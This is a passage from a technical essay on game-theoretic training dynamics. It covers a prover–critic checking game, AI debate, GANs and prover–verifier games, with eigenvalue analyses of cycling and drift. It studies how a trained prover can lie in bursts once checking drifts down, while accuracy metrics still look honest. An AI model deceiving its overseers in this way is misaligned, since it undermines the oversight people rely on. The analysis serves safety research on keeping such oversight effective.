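At a point on the line, the eigenvalues of J are 1.25c − 0.25 and 0. The positive eigenvalue is the prover's payoff margin, which drives the lying rate back to zero. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to movement along the line, which nothing corrects, so the equilibrium is neutrally stable. For example, if the critic checks half the answers and the prover starts lying 1% of the time, the lying rate returns to zero, but c settles at about 50.8% instead of returning to 50%.

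Noise can move play far along the line. While the prover is honest, the critic's reward doesn't depend on what it does, so c moves only because of other things, such as judge errors, weight decay or training on other tasks. Suppose these shift c by 0.005 per step in random directions. The typical displacement after n steps is 0.005√n, so c can drift from 0.5 to 0.2 in about 3,600 steps. The prover's answers stay correct throughout, so a developer who tracks only accuracy sees no change.

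Once c is below 0.2, lying pays and l starts to grow. The lies reward the critic for checking, so c rises again and the lying eventually ends. If l is close to zero when c has the value c₀, dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

−ln(1 − l) = 0.2 ln(c/c₀) + 0.8 ln((1 − c)/(1 − c₀)).

With c₀ = 0.1, lying peaks at about 4% as c passes 0.2, and it dies out when c reaches about 0.33. With c₀ = 0.01, lying peaks at about 35%. Lying therefore peaks higher the further checking has fallen before lies return. An extremely honest prover is slow to return to lying, because l grows at an exponential rate of at most 0.25 even if the critic never checks. A prover that lies once in a million answers takes at least 37 units of time to reach 1%, and checking can fall further during that time.

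### Which way drift pushes

Evolutionary game theorists met the same problem in models of how populations learn. In *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection*, Binmore and Samuelson (1999) observe that equilibria which differ only in how players would respond to moves nobody makes tend to form connected sets. Learning alone doesn't select a point in such a set, and the set's stability can depend critically on small perturbations, which they call drift, so they argue that a model should include drift explicitly. In an earlier version, they give a sufficient condition for drift to create a strongly stable point near such a set.

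In *Learning To Be Imperfect*, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) analyzed a game in which a proposer makes either a high offer, which gives each player 2, or a low offer. If the responder accepts the low offer, the proposer gets 3 and the responder gets 1. If the responder refuses it, both get nothing. High offers are an equilibrium if responders would refuse a low offer at least a third of the time. When nobody makes low offers, being willing to refuse them doesn't change a responder's payoff, so these equilibria form a line like the one in the checking game.

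Gale and colleagues then added a small drift that pushes each population towards an even mix of its two options. Drift among proposers produces some low offers, and responders who refuse them get a lower payoff, so refusal becomes less common. Drift among responders keeps some of them refusing. A stable point near the line survives if the responders' drift is more than 3 + 2√2 (about 5.8) times the proposers'. Otherwise play ends with low offers that responders accept. Only the ratio matters in the limit of small drift, so making both drifts tiny does not remove the effect.

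In the checking game, stray errors by the prover have the opposite effect, because lies reward checking. To see how much this helps, add two terms to the replicator equations. Honest answers turn into lies at a small rate s, and the critic drifts at a small rate ε towards a default checking rate d. With ρ = s/ε, play comes to rest where

ρc(1 − c)/(c − 0.2) = c − d.

This equation has exactly one solution with c above 0.2, and the eigenvalue test shows that it attracts play.

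| Critic's default checking rate d | Ratio of stray lies to critic drift ρ | Checking at rest | Prover's loss from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 79% | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 57% | 0.46 |
| 0 | 1 | 60% | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 27% | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 21% | 0.01 |

A steady drift therefore leaves the prover nearly honest, but it can make the margin very small. In the bottom row, the critic's deterrent is so weak that the prover lies about 100 times as often as it would from stray errors alone. Ratios like that one are to be expected under Gale and colleagues' assumption that players make more errors when less is at stake, because a critic facing an honest prover has nothing at stake.

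They also found that play can stay near a line of equilibria for a long time before leaving, so a run that looks settled may still be moving. A prover–verifier game that researchers trained on a binary erasure channel also has a line of equilibria.

### A cost of checking removes the honest equilibrium

Now suppose each check costs k = 0.05. If the prover never lies, the critic does best by never checking, but then the prover does best by always lying, so no honest equilibrium remains. If the prover always lies, the critic does best by always checking, and then the prover does better by being honest. The only equilibrium is therefore mixed. The prover is indifferent between lying and being honest at c = 0.2, and the critic is indifferent between checking and not checking at l = 0.05/1.25 = 0.04. At this equilibrium, the prover lies in 4% of its answers, and 3.2% of all answers are lies that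 the critic doesn't check.

Each player's incentives determine the other player's equilibrium rate. At equilibrium, c = t/(1 + t) and l = k/(1 + t), so halving the cost of a check halves the rate of lying. Doubling the prover's gain from an unchecked lie to 0.5 raises checking to 33% and slightly lowers lying, to 3.3%, because unchecked lies now also reduce the critic's payoff more. As k goes to zero, the equilibrium moves to l = 0 and c = 0.2, which is the endpoint of the line of equilibria in the game where checking is free.

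With gradient play on l and c themselves,

dl/dt = 0.25 − 1.25c,  dc/dt = 1.25l − 0.05,

so J = (0, 1.25; −1.25, 0), with eigenvalues ±1.25i. Neither player has any curvature of its own. When lying exceeds 4%, the critic checks more. Once checking exceeds 20%, the prover lies less, and when lying falls below 4% the critic relaxes. Play circles the equilibrium at its starting distance, taking about five units of time per turn.

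Finite steps turn the circle into an outward spiral. When both players update simultaneously with a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + 0.125²), or about 1.0078, so the distance doubles about every 89 steps. Play that starts 0.01 from the equilibrium is 0.04 away after about 180 steps and soon reaches the boundary l = 0. If the algorithm sets negative probabilities to zero, the spiral stops growing there, but play continues to cycle, with lying between 0 and about 9% and checking between about 16% and 25%.

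A developer who stops training at an arbitrary moment gets an arbitrary point on this cycle. If lying is near zero at that point, the prover looks honest, but continued training will bring the lies back. The timing also matters when the developer freezes the critic, because the prover's best reply is constant lying against a critic frozen at c = 0.19 and complete honesty against one frozen at c = 0.21.

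### Why the average can be right while current play is wrong

Over one full cycle, c returns to its starting value, so its changes add up to zero. Since c changes at the rate 1.25l − 0.05, l must average exactly 4% over the cycle. The same argument applied to l shows that c averages 20%, provided that l doesn't hit a boundary. These averages equal the equilibrium values even though play never approaches the equilibrium.

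Large cycles have the same averages as small ones. Under the replicator equation, l and c also circle the equilibrium, and the quantity

0.04 ln l + 0.96 ln(1 − l) + 0.2 ln c + 0.8 ln(1 − c)

stays constant. Starting from l = 0.04 and c = 0.05, checking swings between 5% and 45%, and lying between about 0.05% and 23%. The prover still lies 4% of the time on average, but it does so in bursts separated by long periods of near-perfect honesty.

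So and Ma distinguish convergence of the time average from last-iterate convergence, in which the players' current strategies approach the equilibrium. Many guarantees for learning in games concern regret, the shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight. In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players' average regret goes to zero, their average strategies approach equilibrium play, but their current strategies may still cycle. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, study when players in a repeated debate game can efficiently keep their regret low. A developer could not infer from low regret alone how honest the final debater is.

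A developer could in principle deploy the average by saving the prover at many points in the cycle and picking one saved version at random for each question. The overall rate of lying would then be 4%. Averaging the networks' weights would not do the same thing, because a network with averaged weights does not generally behave like the average of the networks. Even with random selection, some questions would go to versions that lie far more than 4% of the time.

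### What simple learning rules cannot do

The cycling also occurs outside gradient play. Crawford's *Learning behavior and mixed-strategy Nash equilibria* (1985) is an early work on the failure of adaptive players to settle at mixed equilibria. According to So and Ma, it is one of the works that attribute this failure to the zero trace of J.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that the obstacle to convergence is the players' limited information. They call a learning rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments depend on its own payoff function and everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoff functions. They proved that no smooth, continuous-time uncoupled rule that uses only current strategies is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium.

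One of their proofs carries over to the checking game. The critic's cost k doesn't appear in the prover's payoff, so an uncoupled prover must follow the same rule whatever k is. The equilibrium value of l is k/1.25, so varying k gives a range of equilibria, all with c = 0.2. The prover's rule must leave l unchanged at each of them. A small change in l alone therefore has no effect on how the prover adjusts, and the prover's diagonal entry in J is zero. Changing the prover's gain from lying, but not the critic's payoff, changes the equilibrium value of c but not that of l, so by the same argument the critic's diagonal entry is also zero. The eigenvalues then sum to zero, so they cannot both have positive real parts.

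With two players, the eigenvalues can still be imaginary, as they are here. Hart and Mas-Colell use a three-player game in which each player wants to mismatch the next. By the same argument, play in that game moves away from the equilibrium in at least one direction, unless an eigenvalue is zero.

Hart and Mas-Colell note an exception to the theorem: uncoupled rules can converge in special families such as two-player zero-sum games, where a player's own payoffs reveal the opponent's. Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria, in which the players' choices may depend on each other as if a shared signal coordinated them. *An Impossibility Theorem in Game Dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves, without relying on uncoupledness, that in some games every rule that computes the next strategies from the current ones fails to reach a Nash equilibrium from some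 starting points. This result concerns convergence from all starting points, so it does not rule out local stability at a particular equilibrium.

So and Ma ask which mixed equilibria a gentler learning rule can reach. Their central condition, uniform stability, requires the eigenvalues to stay purely imaginary when each player's gradient is multiplied by any positive factor or, if a player has several parameters, by any positive definite matrix. The checking game meets this condition. Multiplying the prover's gradient by h₁ and the critic's by h₂ changes the eigenvalues to ±1.25i√(h₁h₂), which are still imaginary. If both players instead gained by moving in the same direction, the off-diagonal entries would have the same sign, one eigenvalue would be negative, and play would move away from the equilibrium.

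If uniform stability holds throughout a neighbourhood of a mixed equilibrium, no nearby joint change makes every player better off, ignoring the terms in each player's payoff that the player cannot influence. The condition therefore does not rule out collusion. In the costly checking game, both players gain if lying falls to 3% and checking to 19% together, but they gain only through those terms, so the game still meets the condition.

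In So and Ma's learning rule, each player moves a fraction η of the way towards a smoothed best reply in every round. The smoothing has a weight β, and the resting point approaches the Nash equilibrium as β shrinks. If uniform stability holds around the equilibrium, play that starts close enough converges for every β if η is small enough. If uniform stability fails at the equilibrium itself, some forms of smoothing make the resting point unstable at every η once β is small.

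Greater accuracy requires smaller steps. With entropy smoothing in the checking game, the step size η must be below about 0.58 at β = 0.05 and below about 0.025 at β = 0.01. In general, η must shrink like β², so the error after T rounds falls only like 1/√T.

### Methods that damp the rotation

Several changes to the training algorithm or the payoffs make play settle. Some also move the resting point, which changes how often the prover lies. The table compares the changes for the costly checking game with steps of 0.1.

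| Method | Distance from the resting point | Lying at rest | Checking at rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient steps | Doubles in about 89 steps | 4% | 20% |
| Alternating steps | Stays bounded | 4% | 20% |
| Extragradient | Halves in about 89 steps | 4% | 20% |
| Optimistic steps | Halves in about 87 steps | 4% | 20% |
| Entropy bonus of weight 0.01 | Halves in about 57 steps | 3.0% | 23% |
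| Checking cost of 0.125c² instead of 0.05c | Halves in about 147 steps | 4% | 20% |

As in the one-claim debate, an entropy bonus of weight β adds curvature to each player's objective: β/(l(1 − l)) for the prover and β/(c(1 − c)) for the critic. At β = 0.01 the eigenvalues become about 0.20 ± 1.24i, so play that starts near the equilibrium converges to it.

The effect on honesty depends on the weight β. At β = 0.05 the prover lies only 1.7% of the time and the critic checks 36% of answers, because the bonus gives the critic some reward for checking. At β = 0.2 checking rises to 57%, but lying rises to 8.8%, because the bonus also rewards the prover for mixing in lies. In *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, Fudenberg and Kreps (1992) studied convergence to mixed play using a related idea from John Harsanyi, which is to add small random disturbances to the payoffs.

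An extragradient step takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and applies them from the original point. The critic therefore responds to how much the debater would lie after the trial step. For each eigenvalue λ, the factor that multiplies the deviation from equilibrium at each step changes from 1 − ηλ to 1 − ηλ + η²λ². For λ = 1.25i and η = 0.1, its size is about 0.992, which is below 1, so the deviation shrinks. Each step requires two gradient evaluations.

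An optimistic step avoids extragradient's extra gradient evaluation by using twice the current gradient minus the previous one. Neither method changes the equilibrium, and both pull toward it more weakly as the step size shrinks. At a step size of 0.01, extragradient takes nearly 9,000 steps to halve the distance to the equilibrium.

**Higher-order dynamics.** Optimistic steps give a learner a simple form of memory. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2026) studies continuous-time rules in which each player keeps extra variables that store information about past payoffs. A player can use these variables to estimate how its payoffs are changing and respond to the predicted payoffs. If both players in the checking game look ahead by 0.1 units of time and predict the trend perfectly, the gap shrinks at a rate of about 0.15.

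Toonsi and Shamma prove that if a finite game has an isolated equilibrium in which every player uses all its options, and a regularity condition holds, then some such rule makes that equilibrium locally stable. Stability persists under small changes in the payoffs. Because the players still need no access to each other's payoff functions, the theorem shows that Hart and Mas-Colell's result depends on excluding memory as well as on uncoupledness.

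However, no single higher-order rule works for every game. Toonsi and Shamma construct two games for which no such rule can learn both mixed equilibria. They also show that some equilibria can be learned only if the added memory is itself unstable. This is a serious drawback because they link stable memory to the ability to learn a best reply once the environment stops changing.

**Slight curvature.** Play can reach the equilibrium even if only one player has curvature. Suppose the total cost of checking is 0.125c² instead of 0.05c, so that the marginal cost rises with c. The marginal cost at c = 0.2 is still 0.05, so the equilibrium doesn't move, but the critic now has a curvature of 0.25, and the eigenvalues become 0.125 ± 1.24i. The prover still has no curvature, but play reaches the equilibrium because rotation keeps turning errors in l into errors in c, which the critic's curvature reduces.

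Wang and Chizat (2023), in *Local Convergence of Gradient Methods for Min-Max Games*, prove a general version for zero-sum games. It applies to the costly checking game because adding 0.05c to the prover's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing the prover's incentives. S and A are again the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of J. The theorem assumes that J is invertible and that S has no negative eigenvalues. Under these assumptions, gradient play with small steps converges locally if and only if no eigenvector of A lies in the null space of S. Any nonzero curvature meets this condition for almost every interaction between the players.

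The exceptions matter when a network learns separate tasks. If a critic checks both mathematics and biology answers, and the tasks do not interact, curvature in the mathematics task does not stop cycling in biology. If they do interact, a little curvature in one task can help stop cycling in the other. Wang and Chizat show that when rotation is strong and the directions of interaction are random, the speed of convergence typically depends on the average curvature over all directions, provided that the curvature is well spread out, whereas in ordinary minimisation it depends on the smallest curvature.

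Because steps are finite, simultaneous updates in the checking game converge only if the critic's curvature exceeds 1.5625 times the step size, or about 0.16 at a step size of 0.1. The result on partial curvature therefore doesn't guarantee convergence at an ordinary learning rate. The table matches Wang and Chizat's comparison of algorithms, in which rotation increases the distance from equilibrium under simultaneous steps, reduces it under extragradient, and, to the same order, does neither under alternating steps.

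### Defensive mixing in debates between language models

Mixed play may also arise when language models debate. *DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that debate-style learning can settle into defensive mixing. In its example, one agent proposes a solution and another criticises it. If the proposer always argues in the same way, the critic can prepare a targeted reply, so the proposer varies its proposals and the critic varies its objections. Neither agent then commits to the approach that would be best for them jointly.

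Their theorem assumes, rather than proves, that the agents keep mixing in this way. It also assumes that some of their options are clearly worse than others, and derives a loss that grows in proportion to the number of training rounds. It measures this loss by the sum of the agents' rewards, which is a poor measure of honesty in a debate. In a zero-sum debate that sum is always zero. In the costly checking game it is −0.05c, so the sum is highest when the critic never checks, however often the prover lies.

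As a remedy, Xie and colleagues propose an entropy bonus whose weight can vary between agents and situations. They prove that the smoothed game has a unique equilibrium if the smallest weight exceeds a constant that measures how strongly the agents' incentives interact. In the checking game the two players' interaction terms cancel, so this constant is zero and any positive weight is enough. This is why the entropy bonus of 0.01 stabilised play above.

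### Rewarding checks when the prover is honest

Damping the rotation makes play settle at the mixed equilibrium, where the prover still lies some of the time. To get a stable honest equilibrium, a developer has to change the incentives so that checking is worthwhile even when the prover never lies.

One way is to plant known lies among the answers the critic sees and reward the critic for catching them. If planted lies make up a share r of the answers, the critic's gain from checking is at least 1.25r − 0.05, even if the prover is always honest. Any share above 4% makes this gain positive. The critic then does best by always checking, the prover does best by never lying, and this pair of strategies is a strict equilibrium. When checking is free, any positive share is enough and reduces the line of equilibria to a single point.

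Training restores checking faster when the share of planted lies is larger. With planted lies in 5% of answers, the critic's margin is only 0.0125, and under the replicator equation a critic facing an honest prover takes about 370 units of time to go from checking half the answers to checking 99%. At 10%, the margin is 0.075 and the time falls to about 61 units. The method works only if the critic cannot distinguish planted lies from the prover's own answers. Otherwise the critic will check only the planted lies, which returns the prover to the original game.

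## Generative adversarial networks: eigenvalues measured at the end of training

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a game between two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into artificial data, usually images, and the discriminator tries to tell this data apart from real data. Each network follows the gradient of its own objective. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs in 2014, and for several years they were among the best image generators. Their training often oscillated or collapsed, so researchers studied their stability more closely than that of any other neural game. Researchers began with proofs and later measured eigenvalues in trained networks. Most of this work dates from 2017 to 2020.

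### When the equilibrium attracts

In a common formulation, the discriminator D chooses its parameters to maximise, and the generator G to minimise,

V = E[f(D(x))] + E[f(−D(G(z)))],

where x is a real example and z is random noise. The original GAN uses f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)), while the Wasserstein GAN uses f(t) = t and limits how steep D can be. If the generator reproduces the data exactly and the discriminator outputs zero everywhere, neither can gain by changing alone. But every generator does equally well against such a discriminator, so the generator has no curvature of its own at this equilibrium.

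Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, proved that the equilibrium can still attract play. With the generator's parameters listed first, the game Jacobian has the form J = (0, B; −Bᵀ, C). The discriminator's curvature C is proportional to −f″(0), which is positive for the original loss. As in the checking game with a rising marginal cost, curvature from one player is enough for stability. The theorem also requires sufficiently expressive networks, and its main version assumes that the generator can match the data. For the Wasserstein loss, f″ is zero, so C is too, and Nagarajan and Kolter show that training can cycle indefinitely.

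In the same year, Mescheder and colleagues traced poor convergence in GANs to eigenvalues with zero real part or a large imaginary part. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) followed with the Dirac-GAN, which is small enough to solve by hand. All the real data sit at the point 0, the generator puts all its output at a point θ, and the discriminator computes D(x) = ψx. The generator minimises f(ψθ) and the discriminator maximises it. The eigenvalues at θ = ψ = 0 are ±f′(0)i, or ±0.5i for the original loss, and play circles the equilibrium as in the game with costs xy and −xy. The discriminator's slope is steepest just as the generator reaches the data, so it pushes the generator past the data to the other side.

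Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem doesn't cover this case. The discriminator's curvature depends on how strongly its parameter affects its output on real data, and the output ψx is zero at x = 0 for every ψ. Natural images pose a similar problem, because they probably occupy a thin surface in the space of possible pixel values. If so, nothing pushes the discriminator to become flat in directions that lead off that surface.

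A gradient penalty adds the missing curvature by penalizing the squared slope of the discriminator's output. In the Dirac-GAN, the penalty is (γ/2)ψ², and with the original loss the eigenvalues become γ/2 ± ½√(γ² − 1).

| Penalty γ | Eigenvalues | Play near the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | Circles |
| 0.2 | 0.1 ± 0.49i | Spirals in slowly |
| 1 | 0.5, twice | Converges without rotating |
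| 4 | 0.06 and 3.94 | Converges slowly, because the discriminator barely reacts |

Mescheder and colleagues proved that a penalty on real data alone makes training converge locally in general GANs if the generator can match the data and some regularity conditions hold. They also used the penalty to train a generator on all 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photo collection. Without it, the generator soon produced only a few kinds of image.

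Later work still uses the Dirac-GAN as a first test. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* finds the same imaginary eigenvalues for a newer loss, which also needs a gradient penalty. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) makes the equilibrium attracting by pulling the generator towards a running average of its own past parameters. But an attracting point need not be a good one. *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* (2026) studies a larger solvable model and gives conditions under which a state where the generator has learned nothing is stable.

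### How to estimate eigenvalues in a large network

These proofs mostly assume that the generator can reproduce the data, which real generators rarely do. Finding out where training ends up therefore requires examining J in a trained network. For a network with a million parameters, J has a trillion entries, but one can estimate its eigenvalues without constructing the full matrix.

The method needs only the product of the matrix with a vector u. The dot product of the stacked gradient ω with u is a single number, and automatically differentiating it gives Jᵀu, which takes as much computation as a few ordinary gradients. Jᵀ has the same eigenvalues as J, so either matrix works. The simplest procedure is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix until the component with the largest eigenvalue outgrows the rest. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning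 in Neural Networks* (2026) applies it to the Hessians of single networks. The eigenvalues of a game can come in complex pairs, so researchers use a sparse solver, which combines several such products and returns the leading k eigenvalues together.

One clearly negative eigenvalue in either player's own Hessian is enough to show that a point is not a local Nash equilibrium, but showing that a point attracts requires establishing that no eigenvalue of J has a negative real part. The largest eigenvalues cannot establish that. In one of the linear-quadratic games above, the unstable pair had a real part of only −0.01, and a solver that computes the largest eigenvalues would miss such a pair in a big network. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) describes how to request the eigenvalues with the smallest real parts instead.

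The same work also tests for a leader–follower equilibrium, which requires the Hessian of the leader's cost with the follower's reply taken into account. Multiplying a vector by this Hessian requires solving a linear system in the follower's own Hessian. An iterative solver gives an approximate solution, but some solvers fail if the follower's cost is nearly flat in some directions.

### Stable points with good samples that are not equilibria

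Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, made the most detailed measurements of this kind. They trained GANs on three datasets:

- 10,000 numbers drawn from a mixture of two bell curves, with one hidden layer in each network;
- MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with convolutional networks;
- CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with a deeper residual network.

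They used two losses on each dataset. One was the non-saturating loss, where the generator maximises the probability the discriminator gives to its outputs being real, so the game is not exactly zero-sum. The other was the Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty that pulls the discriminator's slope towards 1 rather than 0. For the number mixture, they used extragradient steps on the full dataset because plain gradient descent did not converge. For the images, they used Adam and a version of Adam with extragradient steps, and based their main results on the latter.

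For each trained pair of networks, they first confirmed that the combined gradient was small, since the eigenvalue test means little far from a fixed point. They then computed the leading eigenvalues of J, which show whether nearby play converges to the point and how strongly it rotates, and the leading eigenvalues of each player's own Hessian.

Most of the trained pairs looked stable because the eigenvalues computed for them had positive real parts. Large imaginary parts confirmed that the rotation known from toy games also occurs in practical networks. The eigenvalues lay close to the imaginary axis under the non-saturating loss, and the penalised Wasserstein loss moved them to the right, as the theory of penalties suggests. However, at least one pair had eigenvalues with negative real parts and still performed about as well as the stable ones, and Adam reached an unstable point on CIFAR-10.

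The generator's own Hessian had significant negative eigenvalues in every case. The generator was therefore at a saddle of its loss, and a small change could have lowered that loss if the discriminator had stayed fixed. On CIFAR-10 with the non-saturating loss, the discriminator was at a saddle too. The stable pairs were non-Nash attractors, like the origin of the pinned game. Berard and colleagues compare the generator to a ball on a rotating saddle, which stays near the centre because the saddle turns before the ball can roll off.

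The samples were nevertheless good, which led Berard and colleagues to ask whether a GAN needs a Nash equilibrium at all. But they measured eigenvalues at the parameters that had scored best during training, so they had partly selected for good samples. The experiment therefore shows that a GAN can produce good images away from a Nash equilibrium, but not that such points usually produce them. The evidence that the generator was at a saddle is also stronger than the evidence that the points were stable, because the solver returned only the eigenvalues of largest magnitude.

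Other measurements were more mixed. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* reports the six smallest and six largest eigenvalues for small GANs trained on clusters of points in the plane. With four clusters, ordinary training ended near a point that met the conditions for a leader–follower equilibrium but not for a Nash equilibrium, although the generator's eigenvalues were nearly zero. With eight clusters and a different loss, ordinary training cycled until the learning rates had decayed, then apparently reached a Nash equilibrium. On the same eight clusters, a rule in which the generator's update accounts for the discriminator's response converged to a leader–follower equilibrium that was not Nash. Non-Nash attractors are therefore common but not universal in trained GANs, and the learning rule affects which kind of point training reaches.

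### Freezing the discriminator

Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, tested for equilibrium without computing any eigenvalues. They trained three standard kinds of GAN on MNIST and on photographs of faces, for 200,000 generator updates each. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 updates. If a GAN had been at a Nash equilibrium, its generator could not have lowered its loss. In all six experiments the loss fell rapidly from the start, and the images lost all their quality.

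This test rules out an equilibrium, but it cannot distinguish a non-Nash attractor from a cycle that training was passing through. Berard and colleagues' check on the size of the gradient helps make that distinction.

Farnia and Ozdaglar also proved that some GAN games have no Nash equilibrium. In their examples, the real data follow a bell curve wider than any the generator can produce. In a simplified version, the real data have mean 0 and variance 1.25. The generator outputs z + u, where z has mean 0 and variance 1, and it controls only the shift u. The discriminator scores a point x by ax² + bx, and maximises the average score of real data minus that of generated data, less a penalty ½(a² + b²). Training can rest at u = 0, b = 0 and a = 0.25, where the discriminator gives higher scores to points farther from zero because the real data are more spread out than the generated data.

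Against that fixed discriminator, the generator's cost varies as −u²/4, so the generator lowers its cost by shifting all its output to one side. If the discriminator keeps learning, it adjusts b to penalise the shift. For u and b together, J is (−0.5, −1; 1, 1), with trace and determinant both 0.5, and a returns to 0.25 on its own, so play that starts near the resting point converges to it. Only the discriminator's learning keeps the generator there, so freezing the discriminator lets the generator move away, which is consistent with the collapse in the experiments.

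*Implicit competitive regularization in GANs* (2019) argues that such points, which are stable only because both networks train at once, help explain why GANs work. Farnia and Ozdaglar instead propose a weaker equilibrium, in which the discriminator may improve its reply within a limited neighbourhood before the generator's choice is assessed. The size of that neighbourhood determines how close the concept is to Nash or to leader–follower equilibrium, as *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) explains.

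### Measurements since 2025

*Limited-Memory LRSGA* (2025) also studied a GAN trained on MNIST. It recorded the parameters during training, compressed them to 40 dimensions, and fitted a matrix that maps each recorded state to the next. If the matrix has an eigenvalue with magnitude above 1, a deviation should grow. With Adam at its own best learning rate, the largest eigenvalue had magnitude 1.48, even though the losses were steady. With a low-rank correction for rotation, the largest magnitude was 1.06.

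These figures are weak evidence about J. The fitted matrix describes the path that training took, not how training would respond to a push in another direction. Taken literally, a factor of 1.48 would multiply a deviation by 50 over ten recorded states, which is hard to reconcile with steady losses. The value of 1.06 is also labelled marginally stable, although it falls outside the paper's tolerance of 0.05 around 1.

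Adam and momentum complicate the test further, because the matrix that governs training then covers the optimiser's memory of earlier steps as well as the parameters. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) shows that such a matrix can amplify a disturbance over many steps even when all its eigenvalues indicate stability. A run could leave the neighbourhood of an attracting point while the disturbance grows.

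Work on self-play between language models has used coarser diagnostics than eigenvalues. *Seirênes* (2026) trains an adversary to write misleading context for mathematics problems and a reasoner to solve them anyway. To check stability, it extended a run of a 7-billion-parameter model to about three times the usual length, and accuracy and optimisation statistics stayed steady. Theory is of little help with the final model. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves convergence for the average over training, but acknowledges that practitioners evaluate the last model.

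### What carries over to debate

Steady training curves are poor evidence of equilibrium in GANs, and the same caution applies to debaters whose win rates have levelled off. Farnia and Ozdaglar's experiments show that the freezing test suggested earlier for debaters can reveal when practical networks are not at equilibrium.

The eigenvalues could in principle also be measured for debaters, but the measurements would be noisier. A generator receives an exact gradient through the discriminator for each batch of images. A debater's output is text, so its gradient has to be estimated from the verdicts on sampled debates, and estimating second derivatives takes many more samples. Noise could easily hide a small negative eigenvalue. Strongly negative curvature in one debater's own loss would be easier to detect and would be enough to show that the point is not an equilibrium.

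Berard and colleagues' reassurance about good samples does not carry over to debate. Anyone can judge a generated face by looking at it, whether or not the networks are at an equilibrium. Debate is meant for questions whose answers the judge cannot check directly, so trust in the winning answer depends on the argument about optimal play. That argument does not cover non-Nash attractors. Accuracy on questions with known answers is useful evidence, but the debaters may behave differently on the questions for which debate is needed.

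## The prover–verifier game on a binary erasure channel

In a prover–verifier game, a single system, the prover, argues to a judge, the verifier, and both learn. Anil, Zhang and colleagues proposed such games in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) as a way to train a weak but trusted network to get reliable help from a stronger, untrusted one. The verifier tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover sends it a message arguing for "yes", whatever the correct answer is. Their interests conflict when the correct answer is "no" but coincide when it is "yes", so the game is not zero-sum, and the theorem that guarantees the local stability of differential Nash equilibria in zero-sum debates does not apply.

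Anil and colleagues hope that training will produce a proof protocol that meets two requirements from the theory of interactive proofs. The verifier must be complete, meaning that some prover can always convince it when the answer is yes, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it when the answer is no.

### A message that cannot be forged

Their worked example is named after a channel in information theory that either delivers a bit intact or erases it. The input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the correct answer is yes if the input is 1. The verifier sees only the prover's message, which is one of the tokens 0 to K. The prover can send token 0 only when the input is 0, and token 1 only when the input is 1. It can send the other tokens on either input, so they carry no information by themselves.

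Token 1 is therefore an unforgeable proof. In this game, a verifier is complete if it accepts token 1 and sound if it rejects all other tokens.

Since the uninformative tokens are interchangeable, the analysis treats them as a single blank, token 2. Let a be the probability that the prover sends token 1 on input 1, and b the probability that it sends token 0 on input 0. If the verifier accepts token i with probability qᵢ, the prover's loss, summed over the two inputs, is

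L = −a ln q₁ − b ln q₀ − (2 − a − b) ln q₂.

The verifier minimises the same kind of logarithmic loss, but for the correct answer. Anil and colleagues add label smoothing of strength λ, which keeps the verifier's probabilities away from 0 and 1. A verifier that has fully adapted to the prover then has

q₁ = (1 + λ)/(1 + 2λ),  q₀ = λ/(1 + 2λ),  q₂ = (r + λ)/(1 + 2λ),

where r = (1 − a)/(2 − a − b) is the share of blanks that come from input 1. With λ = 0.05, the verifier accepts token 1 about 95.5% of the time and token 0 about 4.5% of the time. It is complete and sound only up to this 4.5% error, but its more likely answer to either token is always correct.

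### What anticipation does to the prover's gradient

A prover that treats the verifier as fixed has the gradients

∂L/∂a = ln q₂ − ln q₁,  ∂L/∂b = ln q₂ − ln q₀.

At a = b = 0.5, half of the blanks come from input 1, so q₂ = 0.5. The gradient in a is ln(0.5/0.955) ≈ −0.65, so gradient descent raises a. On input 1 the prover does better by sending the proof, because the verifier accepts it more often than a blank.

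A prover that anticipates the verifier's response must also account for how its own choices affect q₂. Let D = 1 − a + λ(2 − a − b). Differentiating q₂ adds (1 − b)/D to the gradient in a and subtracts (1 − a)/D from the gradient in b. At a = b = 0.5, D is 0.55, so the term added to the gradient in a is 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. This raises the gradient in a to +0.26, so gradient descent now lowers a.

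| Prover's strategy | Gradient in a, verifier fixed | Gradient in a, anticipating | Gradient in b, verifier fixed | Gradient in b, anticipating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | −0.65 | +0.26 | +2.40 | +1.49 |
| a = 0.9, b = 0.5 | −1.58 | +2.27 | +1.47 | +0.70 |
| a = 1, b = 0.5 | −3.04 | +16.96 | 0 | 0 |

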